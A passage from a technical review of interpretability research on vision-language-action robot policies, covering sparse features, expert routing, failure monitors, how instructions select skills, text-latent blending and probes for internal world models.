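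Smaller changes can be more informative. Jin and colleagues multiplied the activations of two features in the action expert by 1.5 and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. One feature raised the lift by 6.1 cm and the other by 7.2 cm, and all 50 trials still succeeded. These features adjust the movement without replacing it, as the codes in the humanoid's codebook do. The feature that added 6.1 cm came from the random sample, so a feature doesn't need a good score for an event to be useful for steering.

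### Features with more than one number

An ordinary SAE represents each feature with a single number. This works well for a gripper that is either open or closed, but the hand's position above a table needs two numbers, or three with its height. An SAE may divide this continuous space into many small regions and use a separate feature for each.

That division can also affect whether a feature looks memorised. Suppose one feature represents the hand's position above a target and is briefly active twice in every episode, with the same peak activation and run length as the invented grasp feature. The LIBERO classifier gives it a probability of 0.81. If the SAE splits it into ten features that each cover a tenth of the episodes, with everything else unchanged, the probability for each falls to 0.46, so all ten count as memorised even though the policy hasn't changed.

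*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) addresses this with block-sparse features. Each feature is a block of several numbers, usually three, and the whole block is either active or zero. The researchers trained their models on about 52 million token activations from 45,344 episodes. They compared blocks with ordinary SAE features by changing activations to make the robot reach for a different object.

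| Activations changed | SAE features | SAE effect | Blocks | Numbers in those blocks | Block effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the object | 3.5 | 81.9% | 2.2 | 6.5 | 83.8% |
| Image tokens | 36.3 | 97.3% | 20.4 | 61.2 | 84.6% |
| Late token used for the action | 1.0 | 98.2% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 99.7% |

*Average results in new scenes. An effect of 100% means that changing the selected features redirected the reach as much as replacing all the activations at those tokens.*

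In two of the three cases, fewer blocks than SAE features had to be changed, but each block contains three numbers. Counting individual numbers, SAE features needed fewer changes in every case, and they worked better for image tokens. Blocks had a clearer advantage when the robot carried out the whole task. With changes to the object's name, the robot placed the substitute object in the basket in 93.3% of 60 trials using blocks and 75.0% using SAE features.

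One of the blocks is active in π0.5 when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find similar moments in DROID and trained a new policy that did not learn from the actions at those moments. This removed only 1.38% of the training tokens. To test the policy, they closed the gripper before it reached the object and measured how long the robot took to reopen it.

The paper's table gives an average of 12.9 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for ordinary training and 4.3 seconds with random moments removed. Its text instead gives 14.3 seconds, compared with 1.9 for ordinary training, and the table and text also differ on the number of trials. By either set of figures, the robot took at least four times as long as it did with ordinary training. It still completed all 20 trials in which nobody interfered.

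The policy has no memory, so it must detect from its current observation that the gripper needs to open again. The experiment therefore suggests that recovery can be a reactive response learned from a small part of the data. It doesn't show that the block produces the response, because the researchers changed the training instead of the block.

### Building a policy from reusable parts

Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*, build several possible units of skill into the policy instead of searching for them in a finished network. They modify π0 and SmolVLA so that the feed-forward part of the action expert has several slightly different versions, each also called an expert. A small network, the router, takes the images, instruction and robot state as input and selects one version for each action chunk. The researchers provide the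 structure and training determines what each part does, as with the designed movement codes for the simulated rat and humanoid.

Training uses the usual demonstrations, without movement labels, and adds a penalty that discourages the router from sending everything to the same version. Even so, 6 of the 16 versions remained largely unused. Two others each accounted for 35–45% of the choices in five of the ten long LIBERO tasks and almost none in the rest. The router alternated between them within an episode, which is consistent with each handling different phases of a movement. Two more were each specific to a different task, accounting for 67% and 66% of the choices in those tasks.

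Shah and colleagues selected versions by hand to test whether the versions behave differently. Frequent reuse doesn't show this, because the router could always send similar situations to the same version. In one task, a version associated with grasping made the robot grasp a mug, although they report that the router had never selected that version for the task. Another version moved the hand away. Selecting the grasping version again after a missed grasp let the robot recover.

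This kind of intervention can distinguish a reusable movement from a label for a scene, but the evidence consists of a few examples. The versions also sometimes produced movements unrelated to their apparent role. Reported success was comparable to the ordinary policy's, so the division didn't clearly help or harm the robot in familiar tasks.

### Using features to detect failures

If features describe what a policy is doing, they could also warn that something is going wrong. Ahmed and colleagues record which named features are active at each step, how much of the recent past they were active for, and how often they switch on and off. A linear model combines these numbers $z_j$ into a failure score. Compared with an average moment in a successful episode, the score changes by

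$$\Delta s = \sum_j w_j(z_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

Each term is one number's contribution to the score, so the researchers can identify what raised the alarm. Suppose the feature for "bowl grasped" is usually active for 80% of the recent steps in successful episodes, but has been active for none in the current episode. With a weight of −3, it adds 2.4 to the score. If "gripper closing next" has been active for 70% of the recent steps instead of the usual 20%, with a weight of 2, it adds 1. The missing grasp is then the main reason for the alarm.

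In simulation, the researchers moved and rotated objects until π0.5 failed in about 30% of its attempts. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor using the named features reached 0.991, and one using all the activations reached 0.988. The named features caught 99% of failures with false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, while the monitor using all the activations caught 95% with false alarms in 6%.

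The same kind of monitor did worse on a real arm, scoring 0.70 for placing a pot and lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, neither clearly better than chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9–14% of its frames showed the failure. A version of the monitor chosen in advance did better on the stove task, detecting 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm.

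It may be possible to detect failure without relying on a single feature. Yang and Mokalla report in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* that the confidence of probes for π0.5's movement direction predicts failure on LIBERO, and that it was a stronger signal than the confidence of probes for the gripper's state. A comparison with probes trained on random labels showed that meaningful direction labels mattered.

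Explaining a failure is harder than detecting it. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misestimated the bowl's position or triggered the grasp too early. Ahmed and colleagues try to separate these cases by checking whether "gripper closing next" is active before "gripper near bowl". A language model then turns the record of active concepts into a short explanation. It identified the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA episodes and about a third of π0.5's, roughly as often as a simple rule using the same record. The researchers attribute this to a concept list that covers too few phases of the task.

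## How an instruction selects a skill

π0 can put cream cheese in a bowl, and it can put the bowl on top of a cabinet. Yet it usually fails to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet, although it has learned to reach both places. Li (2025), in *Task Reconstruction and Extrapolation for π0 using Text Latent*, used tasks like this to find out whether the policy has learned parts of skills that it could combine, or only whole demonstrations.

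A failure like this can have three causes. The policy may lack the skill, meaning that no instruction or change to its activations would produce it. It may have the skill but fail to select it, because the instruction doesn't determine which task it performs. Or it may be able to select each skill individually but not to recombine their parts in a new order. In the cream cheese example, recombination seems to be the problem, since π0 performs both original tasks when instructed to.

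### A task as an average of activations

Li's main tool is the text latent, an average of the activations that π0 computes for the words of an instruction. He ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of a task and recorded these activations at every time step:

$$\mathcal{T} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{t} h^{\text{text}}_{k,t}$$

Here $k$ indexes the demonstrations, $t$ indexes the steps in each, and $N$ is the total number of steps. The words stay the same throughout a demonstration, but their activations change because they also carry information from the images. Li averaged the activations separately for each layer and word position, so the latent has the same shape as the activations from a single step and can be added to them.

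One experiment tested whether a latent can substitute for the instruction by replacing every instruction token with a space and adding the latent at every step.

| Input | Object suite | Goal suite | Spatial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal instruction | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Spaces only | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| Spaces and text latent | 94% | 82% | 81% |

*π0's success on three LIBERO suites, as reported by Li.*

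So π0 contains these skills, and the latent can select them. The latent stays the same while the robot reaches, grasps and lets go, so it can't specify which movement comes next. The policy has to determine the next movement from the camera images and the state of the arm.

Li also converted the latents back into text by finding the vocabulary token closest to each position. The resulting strings were mostly unreadable, with an occasional recognisable word such as "black" or "stove". When he gave π0 the strings from the first layer as ordinary instructions, it succeeded in 92% of Object episodes, 66% of Goal episodes and 98% of Spatial episodes. He warns that someone could use such strings to give a robot hidden commands.

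### Blending two tasks

For the cream cheese task, Li kept the new instruction and changed its activations with the latents of the two familiar tasks, $\mathcal{T}^1$ and $\mathcal{T}^2$. His rule adds a mixture of the two, in which the second task has a share $\alpha$, and subtracts the opposite mixture, in which the first task has that share. This simplifies to

$$h' = h + (1-2\alpha)(\mathcal{T}^1 - \mathcal{T}^2)$$

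The share $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over roughly the length of an average episode.

Suppose one activation is 2 in the first task's latent, 6 in the second's and 4 under the new instruction. The edited value rises from 0 to 8, so it starts below the first task's value and ends above the second's, which exaggerates the difference between the tasks. Halfway through, the edit adds nothing and the activation is 4, as it would be without the edit.

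Li tested the method on 20 new tasks, with ten runs each. In every task, the policy had learned to reach both the place to grasp and the place to let go, but no demonstration connected the two.

| Method | Goal-based tasks | Spatial-based tasks | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction only | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| First task's instruction, then the second's | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| New instruction with blended latents | 85% | 81% | 83% |
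| Blank instruction with blended latents | 33% | 18% | 25% |

*π0's success on tasks that combine parts of familiar ones, as reported by Li.*

In the second row, Li left the activations unchanged and switched π0 from the first task's instruction to the second's partway through. This switch alone accounts for 60 of the 74 percentage points that blending adds. Most of the improvement comes from telling π0 what to do first and when to change, which is the part of recombination it can't do itself. Li adjusted the timing by hand for one task, in which the wine bottle stands close to the bowl.

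The low score in the last row could mean that the latents do little without the right words, but it could also result from the formula. With a blank instruction, the policy has no information about the task when the edit passes through zero. The subtraction also removes whatever the two latents have in common.

Switching instructions doesn't help every VLA. It raised π0-FAST's success rate from 15% to 35%, but OpenVLA-OFT never succeeded with it. UniVLA scored 21% with the new instruction, the best of the other VLAs, but only 2% with switching.

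### Composed skills or joined trajectories

Li concludes that π0 has learned separate skill representations that can be combined. A simpler possibility is that the policy plays the first half of one stored trajectory and the second half of another.

Suppose such a join has to take the cream cheese to the cabinet, with the cheese at 10 cm along a line, the bowl at 20 cm and the cabinet at 50 cm. In the demonstration of the second task, the hand grasps the bowl and carries it 30 cm to the cabinet. If the policy grasps the cheese and replays those 30 cm of movement, it stops at 40 cm, short of the cabinet. If it has stored the positions on the way to the cabinet, or is drawn to the cabinet as an attractor, it reaches the cabinet from either start. Success on the new tasks is therefore evidence against joined lists of movements, unless the gaps between the starting points happen to be small,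 but not against joined lists of positions.

The second demonstration also begins with a reach for the bowl, which the policy must skip because the hand already holds the cheese. The latent does not mark where the reach ends, so π0 has to detect from the images or the arm's state that it is time to carry something. A policy that repeatedly looked up the closest recorded situation could do this too.

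Li's own tests with rearranged objects suggest that the parts are movements to places rather than to particular objects. In one task, orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been in training, and the bottle was elsewhere within reach. When Li used the words and latent from a wine bottle task, the arm picked up the orange juice. Across four such tasks, the method succeeded in 85% of runs. Similarly, the latent for placing something on the stove made π0 put objects into a basket at the stove's old position, wherever the stove now was.

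These parts are reusable, because the same carrying movement works with different objects and from different starting points. But they are less general than "pick up the cream cheese" and "put it on the cabinet" suggest. Repeating the blending with the cheese or the cabinet moved by a few centimetres could show how much less general they are.

### Names tied to places

Li found the same reliance on location in the Object suite, where the robot always puts one item into a basket. The item is at the centre of the scene in five of the ten tasks and in the top right corner in the other five. He replaced the instructions for all the central items with "pick up the cream cheese" and those for all the corner items with "pick up the alphabet soup". Four VLAs still put the original item in the basket in 86% to 99% of runs, even though the named item was often elsewhere in the scene.

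He then moved the original items to other places. All four models failed every time. The hand went to the item's old place, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

In Li's interpretation, the name "cream cheese" has come to mean whatever object is where the cream cheese was during training. These tests don't fully separate the effect of the name from that of the scene, because each wrong instruction belonged to a task with the same target location as the right one. The arm would go to that location whether the words or the scene determined its movement. Separating the two effects requires an instruction that conflicts with the scene.

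### Empty and negated instructions

Grant and colleagues took the instruction away altogether and compared success with and without it.

| Model | Object suite | Goal suite | Spatial suite | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 → 31.6 | 92.6 → 5.8 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 86.4 → 56.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 → 96.0 | 98.0 → 12.0 | 92.0 → 58.0 | – |
| X-VLA | 100 → 60.0 | 94.0 → 10.0 | 98.0 → 48.0 | 87.6 → 28.0 |
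| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 → 70.0 | 97.0 → 0.0 | – | 83.0 → 67.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 → 0.0 | – | – | – |

*Success in percent with the correct instruction and with an empty one, as reported by Grant and colleagues. X-VLA's first figure for the long tasks comes from a separate batch.*

Every model tested on the Goal suite scored lowest on it. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the images don't show which task to perform. A policy that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time, which is close to most of the Goal scores. In the Object suite, the scene usually shows which object is the target, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction.

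Grant and colleagues conclude that policies need language when the scene leaves the task unclear, and that how much language matters varies between models. A wrong instruction can hurt performance as much as a missing one. When they gave π0.5 the instruction for a different Goal task, its success on the original task fell from 91.5% to 0%.

SmolVLA failed in all 500 Object episodes with an empty instruction, although other models could often infer the target from the same scenes. It also failed in all 12 episodes with an empty, one-word or irrelevant instruction, but succeeded in 11 of 12 with the correct one. These results don't show whether SmolVLA depends on the meaning of the words or is simply disrupted by unfamiliar input.

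A negated instruction tests more directly whether a policy understands what it is told. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes, compared with 26 of 30 with the ordinary instruction. The negated sentence still contains all the words that normally identify the task, so we would expect this result from a policy that matches familiar words to a task without having learned what "do not" means.

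Linear probes could still distinguish the kinds of instruction. The researchers report above 99% accuracy in the late layers of every model that takes instructions, but their table gives this result only for π0.5, at 99.3%. As with the decoded cup position in the earlier example, this accuracy doesn't mean the policy uses the difference.

They also changed the object's name in the instruction and measured where π0.5's hand ended up. In 220 Object episodes, the name explained only about 6% of the variation in final position, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task, but that the name doesn't determine where the hand goes. Final position is a poor measure of this because every Object task ends at the basket, so the hand could reach for different objects and still finish in the same place.

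### Restoring a missing goal

If the vision-language part selects the goal, the right change to its activations should make the policy perform a chosen task without any instruction. Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing each instruction with filler, a string of function words with the same number of tokens. They then measured how the activations at each word position $i$ differed between the true instruction and the filler:

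$$d_i = \bar{h}_i^{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_i^{\text{filler}}$$

One edit adds $d_i$ back at each position. A simpler edit averages the differences over all positions and steers every position with that average direction, at a strength proportional to the size of the original activations.

| Input and edit | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
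| Filler, no edit | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Filler, difference at each position | – | 52% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
| Filler, single direction | 75% | 0% | – | – | – |
| Filler, random direction | 4% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 20% |

*Success on the chosen task, from counts reported by Grant and colleagues. SmolVLA performed Object tasks and the other models Goal tasks.*

In π0.5, adding a single direction at layer 2 restored most of the lost success. Ten directions were tested, each for a different task in the same Goal scene, and nine worked. A direction taken from another task almost never produced the chosen task. This is good causal evidence that the edited activations select a task, because the policy still receives the usual images and has to compute the movements, and the rest of the network works normally.

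Like the features for remembered episodes, the direction could select a skill that another part of the network holds in any of the three forms. Grant and colleagues also took the activations for the true instruction from the same scene, so the edit restores a goal that the policy could already carry out there. They didn't test whether the edit could override a competing instruction or select the same task in a new scene.

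The form of the signal depends on the model. In SmolVLA, each word position needs a separate edit. X-VLA's encoder spreads information about the instruction into the image tokens, so the researchers had to edit those as well. In OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images and words in one stack, none of their edits clearly worked.

### Asking for another object in the same scene

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions that conflict with the scene. The researchers changed only the instruction, replacing the name of the object to pick up with that of another visible object within reach. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which also learn to predict future video.

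| Policy and setting | Went for the new object | Completed the task with it | Went for the original object | Completed the task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
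| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

*Behaviour after the instruction changed to name a different object, as reported by Jiang and colleagues. The LIBERO results are from the Object suite.*

This adds to Li's account of names and places. When the instruction named a substitute item, the arm almost always went for the scene's original target. If the name alone sent the arm to a remembered place, naming an item demonstrated in the corner should often have sent the arm there, even when the original target was at the centre. The scene must therefore have helped select the place, unless nearly all the substitutes came from tasks with the same target location.

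The robots may also have lacked the requested skill. Li's tests suggest that policies trained on the Object suite can't pick up items outside the two trained locations, and some of the substitute objects may have been in other places. However, π0.5's results in LIBERO suggest a problem with selecting the skill. It went for the new object in 13 percent of trials and completed the task in 11.5 percent, a higher success rate per attempt than for the original object. So it had the skill at least in those trials, though they may have been the easiest ones. On the real robot, only about half of its attempts at the new object succeeded, so poor execution probably contributed to the failures there.

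Jiang and colleagues also tested π0.5 with random words in its instructions. Replacing the object names with random nouns barely changed its success on the Object suite, from 98.2% to 96.6%, while replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered it to 64.9%. On the Goal suite, success fell from 98.0% to 81.5% with random nouns and to 11.7% with a random sentence. The scene doesn't identify the task in the Goal suite, and random nouns remove the objects' names, so the remaining verbs, prepositions or sentence structure must usually have been enough to identify it.

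### Where the instruction acts in the network

To see whether a changed instruction reaches the part that generates actions, Jiang and colleagues used each policy's final output layer to get action predictions from its intermediate layers. They then measured how far these predictions moved from those under the original instruction. In all four policies, naming something absent from the scene had the smallest effect, and naming another visible object had a larger one. A random sentence generally had the largest effect. The instruction therefore influences the computation even in trials where the arm goes for the old object. However, they measured only the size of the change, not whether the predictions moved towards the new object.

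They also trained linear probes on the activations of the instruction's words. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning on the robot tasks. This is only weak evidence that the policy represents which object to take, because the words include the object's name. Probes on the same activations also identified the scene almost perfectly, which is more informative because the words don't specify the scene.

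Fine-tuning changed the balance between the two. The researchers split the activations from before and after fine-tuning into 12 shared components and measured how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain:

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{\text{scene and target}} - R^2_{\text{target}}$$

If the target alone explains 30% of the variation and the target and scene together explain 90%, the scene's unique share is 60%. After fine-tuning, the scene's unique share rose and the target's fell for all 12 components at every layer analysed from layer 2 onwards. The activity still contained information about the target, but differences between scenes accounted for more of the variation.

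Another of their measures adds up what the action expert receives from each type of token through attention. In π0.5, words contributed 26–28% of this total on LIBERO but only about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Random sentences still reduced π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO's Object suite and RoboTwin's standard setting. A small contribution can therefore have a large effect on behaviour, as a few numbers can be enough to choose between tasks while the rest of the activations guide the movement.

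Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They changed instructions in five ways:

- replacing words with synonyms;
- using more general words;
- reversing directions such as left and right;
- naming absent objects;
- removing the text.

They then ran the network on the altered instruction while replacing one layer's activations with those from the original run, and measured how much this changed the error in predicting the demonstrated actions. They used 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO's long tasks.

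In GR00T, the instruction had its main effect in roughly the first ten of 32 layers. This effect rose and fell in step with the layers that bring in information from the vision-language part. In π0.5, the effect was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Neither model responded much to the names of absent objects. π0.5 was somewhat more sensitive to verbs than to nouns, which fits its success with random nouns.

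The layer-by-layer map for π0.5 is uncertain because most of it relies on an approximation. Restoring every layer separately is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi estimated the effect from the slope of the error and checked only selected layers exactly. For example, if the error were $a^2$ and restoring a layer changed $a$ from 3 to 1, the slope at 3 would be 6 and the estimated fall would be 12, but the real fall would be 8. The correlation between the estimates and the exact results was 0.95 for GR00T but 0.09 for π0.5, where the estimates for reversed directions had the wrong sign.

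The experiment also can't distinguish a correct response from a harmful one. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", a policy that follows it should produce an action that differs from the demonstrated one, which the experiment counts as a larger error. No robot acted on the altered instructions, so the study shows where language influences the policy but doesn't test whether the policy would perform the requested task.

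In the editing experiments, edits to the vision-language part worked better in early layers than in later ones. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues restored the goal with edits at layers 2 and 5, but edits at layers 9 and 13 had failed in a pilot. Li blended latents in one layer of π0 at a time. Several early layers each gave more than 20% success on the new tasks, and the effect weakened after layer 6. Later edits probably work less well because image tokens and the action expert have already taken information from the unedited words.

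None of these studies finds a single layer where the instruction stops mattering. Its influence depends on the task as well as the layer, since the same kind of policy that picks up the wrong object in the Object suite follows instructions well in the Goal suite. A simple explanation is that each Object scene has only one target in the training data, so a policy can predict the demonstrated actions without using the object's name, whereas in the Goal suite it needs the instruction to predict them.

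If this is right, demonstrations of several tasks in each scene should help. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Wulff and Cangelosi tested a remedy, but Jiang and colleagues point to other researchers' proposals, including adding alternative instructions with matching actions to the training data and steering policies away from what they would do from vision alone.

The goal-restoring edit could help distinguish failing to select a skill from lacking it. Researchers could record the difference $d_i$ for an object in a scene where the policy picks it up, then add $d_i$ in a scene where the policy reaches for something else. If the arm then reached for the named object in its new location, the policy must have had the skill but failed to select it. If the arm went to the object's original location, the edit would have selected a movement tied to that location.

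## Searching robot policies for predictions of what happens next

A policy can select an object to reach for without predicting how the reach will change the scene. It needs such a prediction only if it plans its actions instead of mapping observations directly to them. Several groups have therefore searched VLAs for an internal world model, a representation of how the scene will change, usually in response to the robot's own action.

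Gao and colleagues distinguish a world model, which predicts future states or observations, from a policy, which selects actions and can do so without a separate world model. *AWM-VLA* (2026) describes most vision-language-action models (VLAs) as reactive, with no explicit model of what will happen next. But training could still have produced an implicit model somewhere in the network.

Finding a prediction in a policy requires separating it from the present scene and the intended action, both of which every working policy must compute. Suppose the hand is at 8 cm, the cup is at 20 cm, and the policy is about to move the hand 2 cm toward the cup. The present scene is (8, 20), the intended action is +2, and a prediction would be (10, 20). If the hand were already holding the cup at 8 cm, the prediction for the same action should be (10, 10). The hand's next position is the sum of its present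 position and the action, so a prediction about the cup is the better test.

Predictions also differ in whether they take the action into account. *FutureNav* (2026), a model that follows spoken or written directions through buildings, has one output trained to predict the next state using the action and another trained to predict it without the action. The second output can be accurate simply because robots tend to do the same thing in similar situations.

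### The present scene in OpenVLA

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations from all 33 layers of OpenVLA's language model, counting the input embedding as layer 0. They trained one probe per layer to identify object states, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and another to identify action states, such as whether the robot has grasped the bowl or should now move towards the plate. The data came from five successful episodes of each of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Spatial suite, and no episode was used for both training and testing.

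Probe accuracy was above 90% at most layers and clearly lower at layer 0. Lu and colleagues did not find the order they had expected, with objects encoded in early layers and actions in later ones. They suspect that their data made probing too easy. Apart from two bowls, the objects start in the same places in every task, and the robot always takes a bowl to the plate.

Accuracy can also overstate how well a probe performs. If a relation holds in 5% of the frames, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. The researchers removed labels that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, but did not balance the rest.

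Whatever the right baseline, these probes don't test whether the policy predicts the future, because Lu and colleagues deliberately paired the activations at each step with labels from the same step. The label "should move towards the plate" comes closest to the future, but it describes what the robot is trying to do, and the policy could represent that without representing what will happen. Same-step labels were enough for Lu and colleagues, who passed the probes' output to a symbolic reasoning system that monitors the task as it unfolds.

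### Differences between successive scenes

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for the future directly. Their starting point is the embedding $e_t$, the numbers that represent the camera image when it enters OpenVLA's language model, averaged over all parts of the image. They then asked whether a probe $f$ could use the activations $h_t$ to predict how this embedding will have changed $K$ steps later:

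$$e_{t+K} = e_t + f(h_t)$$

Predicting the change in the embedding is much harder than predicting the next embedding. Successive images are nearly identical, so a probe could score well on the next embedding by copying the current one. For example, if one number in the embedding goes from 5.00 to 5.02, a probe that predicts 5.00 is off by only 0.4%, but it has missed the whole change of 0.02.

Molinari and colleagues used 400 LIBERO episodes, with 66,931 steps in total. They probed four layers at horizons of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps, with linear probes and small nonlinear networks.

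| Horizon $K$ | Long tasks | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 steps | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 steps | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 30 steps | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

*Test score ($R^2$) of the best probe for each horizon and suite, as reported by Molinari and colleagues.*

Probes trained on the embeddings alone served as a comparison. If they had done equally well, the change could have been predicted from the image without OpenVLA's layers. Probes given the activations did better in every suite and at every horizon. In 12 of the 16 cases in the table, the best probe received both the embedding and the activations, so those scores reflect both.

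Of the 128 probes, 123 scored above zero. The researchers also shuffled the labels 100 times for each of these 123, and none of the shuffled versions showed any predictive ability. This rules out a chance association but doesn't establish what the activations contain.

An early checkpoint of OpenVLA gave little evidence of a world model, and its embeddings sometimes outperformed its activations. Molinari and colleagues take this as a hint that the world model emerges with more training. In versions fine-tuned on LIBERO, the activations also had a smaller advantage over the embeddings than in the original model. This is some evidence against the idea that the policy relies on these predictions, because fine-tuning adapts it to the LIBERO tasks.

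### What the present scene already settles

In a demonstration, the next scene depends mostly on the present scene and the demonstrator's action. A good policy has to represent the relevant parts of the scene and compute nearly the same action. A probe can combine the represented scene and action to predict how the scene will change, even if the network never computes that prediction.

The comparison with embeddings does not exclude this, because a probe can do better on activations than on embeddings even when the network has computed only its own action. Suppose a red cup and a blue cup stand on either side of the hand, and the instruction names one of them. Let $r$ be 1 if the red cup is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let $l$ be 1 if the instruction names the red cup and −1 if it names the blue one. The correct movement is $2rl$ cm, where positive means right. If all four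 combinations are equally common, a linear probe that receives $r$ and $l$ predicts the hand's movement with an $R^2$ of 0, because neither number is correlated with their product. A linear probe on a layer that has already computed the action, $2rl$, has an $R^2$ of 1.

A nonlinear probe could learn the product from $r$ and $l$. Molinari and colleagues included nonlinear probes on the embeddings in their baseline, but they acknowledge that 400 episodes may have been too few to train such probes well.

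The early checkpoint fits this explanation too, since a less trained policy presumably computes its actions less well. The rising scores don't distinguish between the explanations either. Molinari and colleagues attribute them to noise, which dominates the change over one step and matters less over 30. But within 30 steps the arm has often moved to the next phase of the task, and that phase is nearly always the same across demonstrations of the same task.

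The paper's own theoretical argument supports the simpler reading. It assumes a fixed policy, so that each scene determines the next, $e_{t+1} = F(e_t)$. Under further conditions, a linear method can then predict the future as accurately as we like, given enough data and enough features of the present. The theorem doesn't require those features to come from a network that makes predictions.

A better control would test different actions in the same scene. Researchers could save the simulator's state, give the network several actions, and carry out each one from that state. In OpenVLA, they could replace the action tokens and read the activations that follow. The activations should then predict what each action does to the objects. Some of the actions should have effects that depend on contact, such as lifting after closing the gripper on the cup or just beside it, so that the result can't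 be predicted by simply adding the hand's movement to its position.

Even this would show only that the network represents the consequences of an action. To show that the network uses this representation, researchers would have to change it and see whether the robot's behavior changes. For example, if some activations seem to encode a prediction that the cup will rise with the hand, researchers could alter them to indicate that the cup will stay on the table, leave the image unchanged, and see whether the robot adjusts its grip. Researchers have tested for plans in simulated agents this way. Molinari and colleagues say that averaging over the image prevented them from intervening.

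In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did intervene, but on how policies use their inputs, not on a prediction. They blocked the tokens that generate the action from attending to the images or, separately, to the text. With the images blocked, π0.5's success rate fell to between 0% and 4% on the four LIBERO suites. With the text blocked, it stayed at 96.5% or higher on three suites and fell to 39% on the long tasks. The text could already have influenced π0.5's image tokens, so this result does not mean that the instruction is irrelevant. OpenVLA never succeeded with the text blocked, but it still succeeded in 44% of Spatial episodes with the images blocked. The same technique would suit a policy that holds its prediction in separate tokens. If blocking those tokens left the robot's behaviour unchanged, the robot wouldn't be using the prediction.

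### Learning about the future from the next actions

Most methods that train a policy to anticipate give it future images or features of them as targets. Yang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPolicy*, use only actions. Their policy $H$ receives a summary $c_t$ of the present scene and outputs the current chunk together with a second set of numbers, the evolved state $\hat{z}$. During training, a second network $\bar{H}$ has to produce the following chunk from $\hat{z}$, with no access to the scene. Leaving out the noise that both networks start from,

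$$(A_{\text{now}}, \hat{z}) = H(c_t), \qquad A_{\text{next}} = \bar{H}(\hat{z})$$

The second network is a slowly updated copy of the first and doesn't learn from its own errors. The only way to reduce those errors is to put more useful information into $\hat{z}$. After training, the researchers discard the second network.

This raised average success from 77.0% to 86.3% on six real-world tasks and from 67.8% to 81.2% on the 50 tasks of MetaWorld. When Yang and colleagues kept the extra task but stopped its error signals from reaching the first network, success on MetaWorld was 67.7%, so the improvement depends on changing what that network represents.

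Researchers tested whether the representation had become more predictive by training linear probes on it to predict the target object's future positions in the camera image.

| Training | Scene summary, RoboTwin | Evolved state, RoboTwin | Scene summary, MetaWorld | Evolved state, MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current chunk only | 16.38 | 15.76 | 2.89 | 2.67 |
| Current chunk, twice as long | 15.28 | 14.06 | 3.00 | 2.73 |
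| With features of future images | 15.10 | 14.07 | 2.78 | 2.55 |
| With next chunk (AdaPolicy) | 10.20 | 9.45 | 2.77 | 2.48 |

*Average error in pixels when predicting the object's future positions, as reported by Yang and colleagues. The RoboTwin results are for one block-stacking task and the MetaWorld results for ten tasks.*

On RoboTwin, most of the improvement already appears in the scene summary, where the error falls by 6.2 pixels. The evolved state reduces the error by less than one more pixel. The summary comes before the part of the network that generates actions, so it may simply encode the object's present position more precisely, which would also help a probe predict where the object will be. Probing for the present position in the same way would test this.

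The actions could again be the cause. To predict the next action chunk, the network needs information about where the arm will go, and a block in the gripper moves with it. Yang and colleagues replaced the demonstrated actions with pure noise in the network's input, so the probe could not read those actions directly, but the network could still have represented the actions it was about to output.

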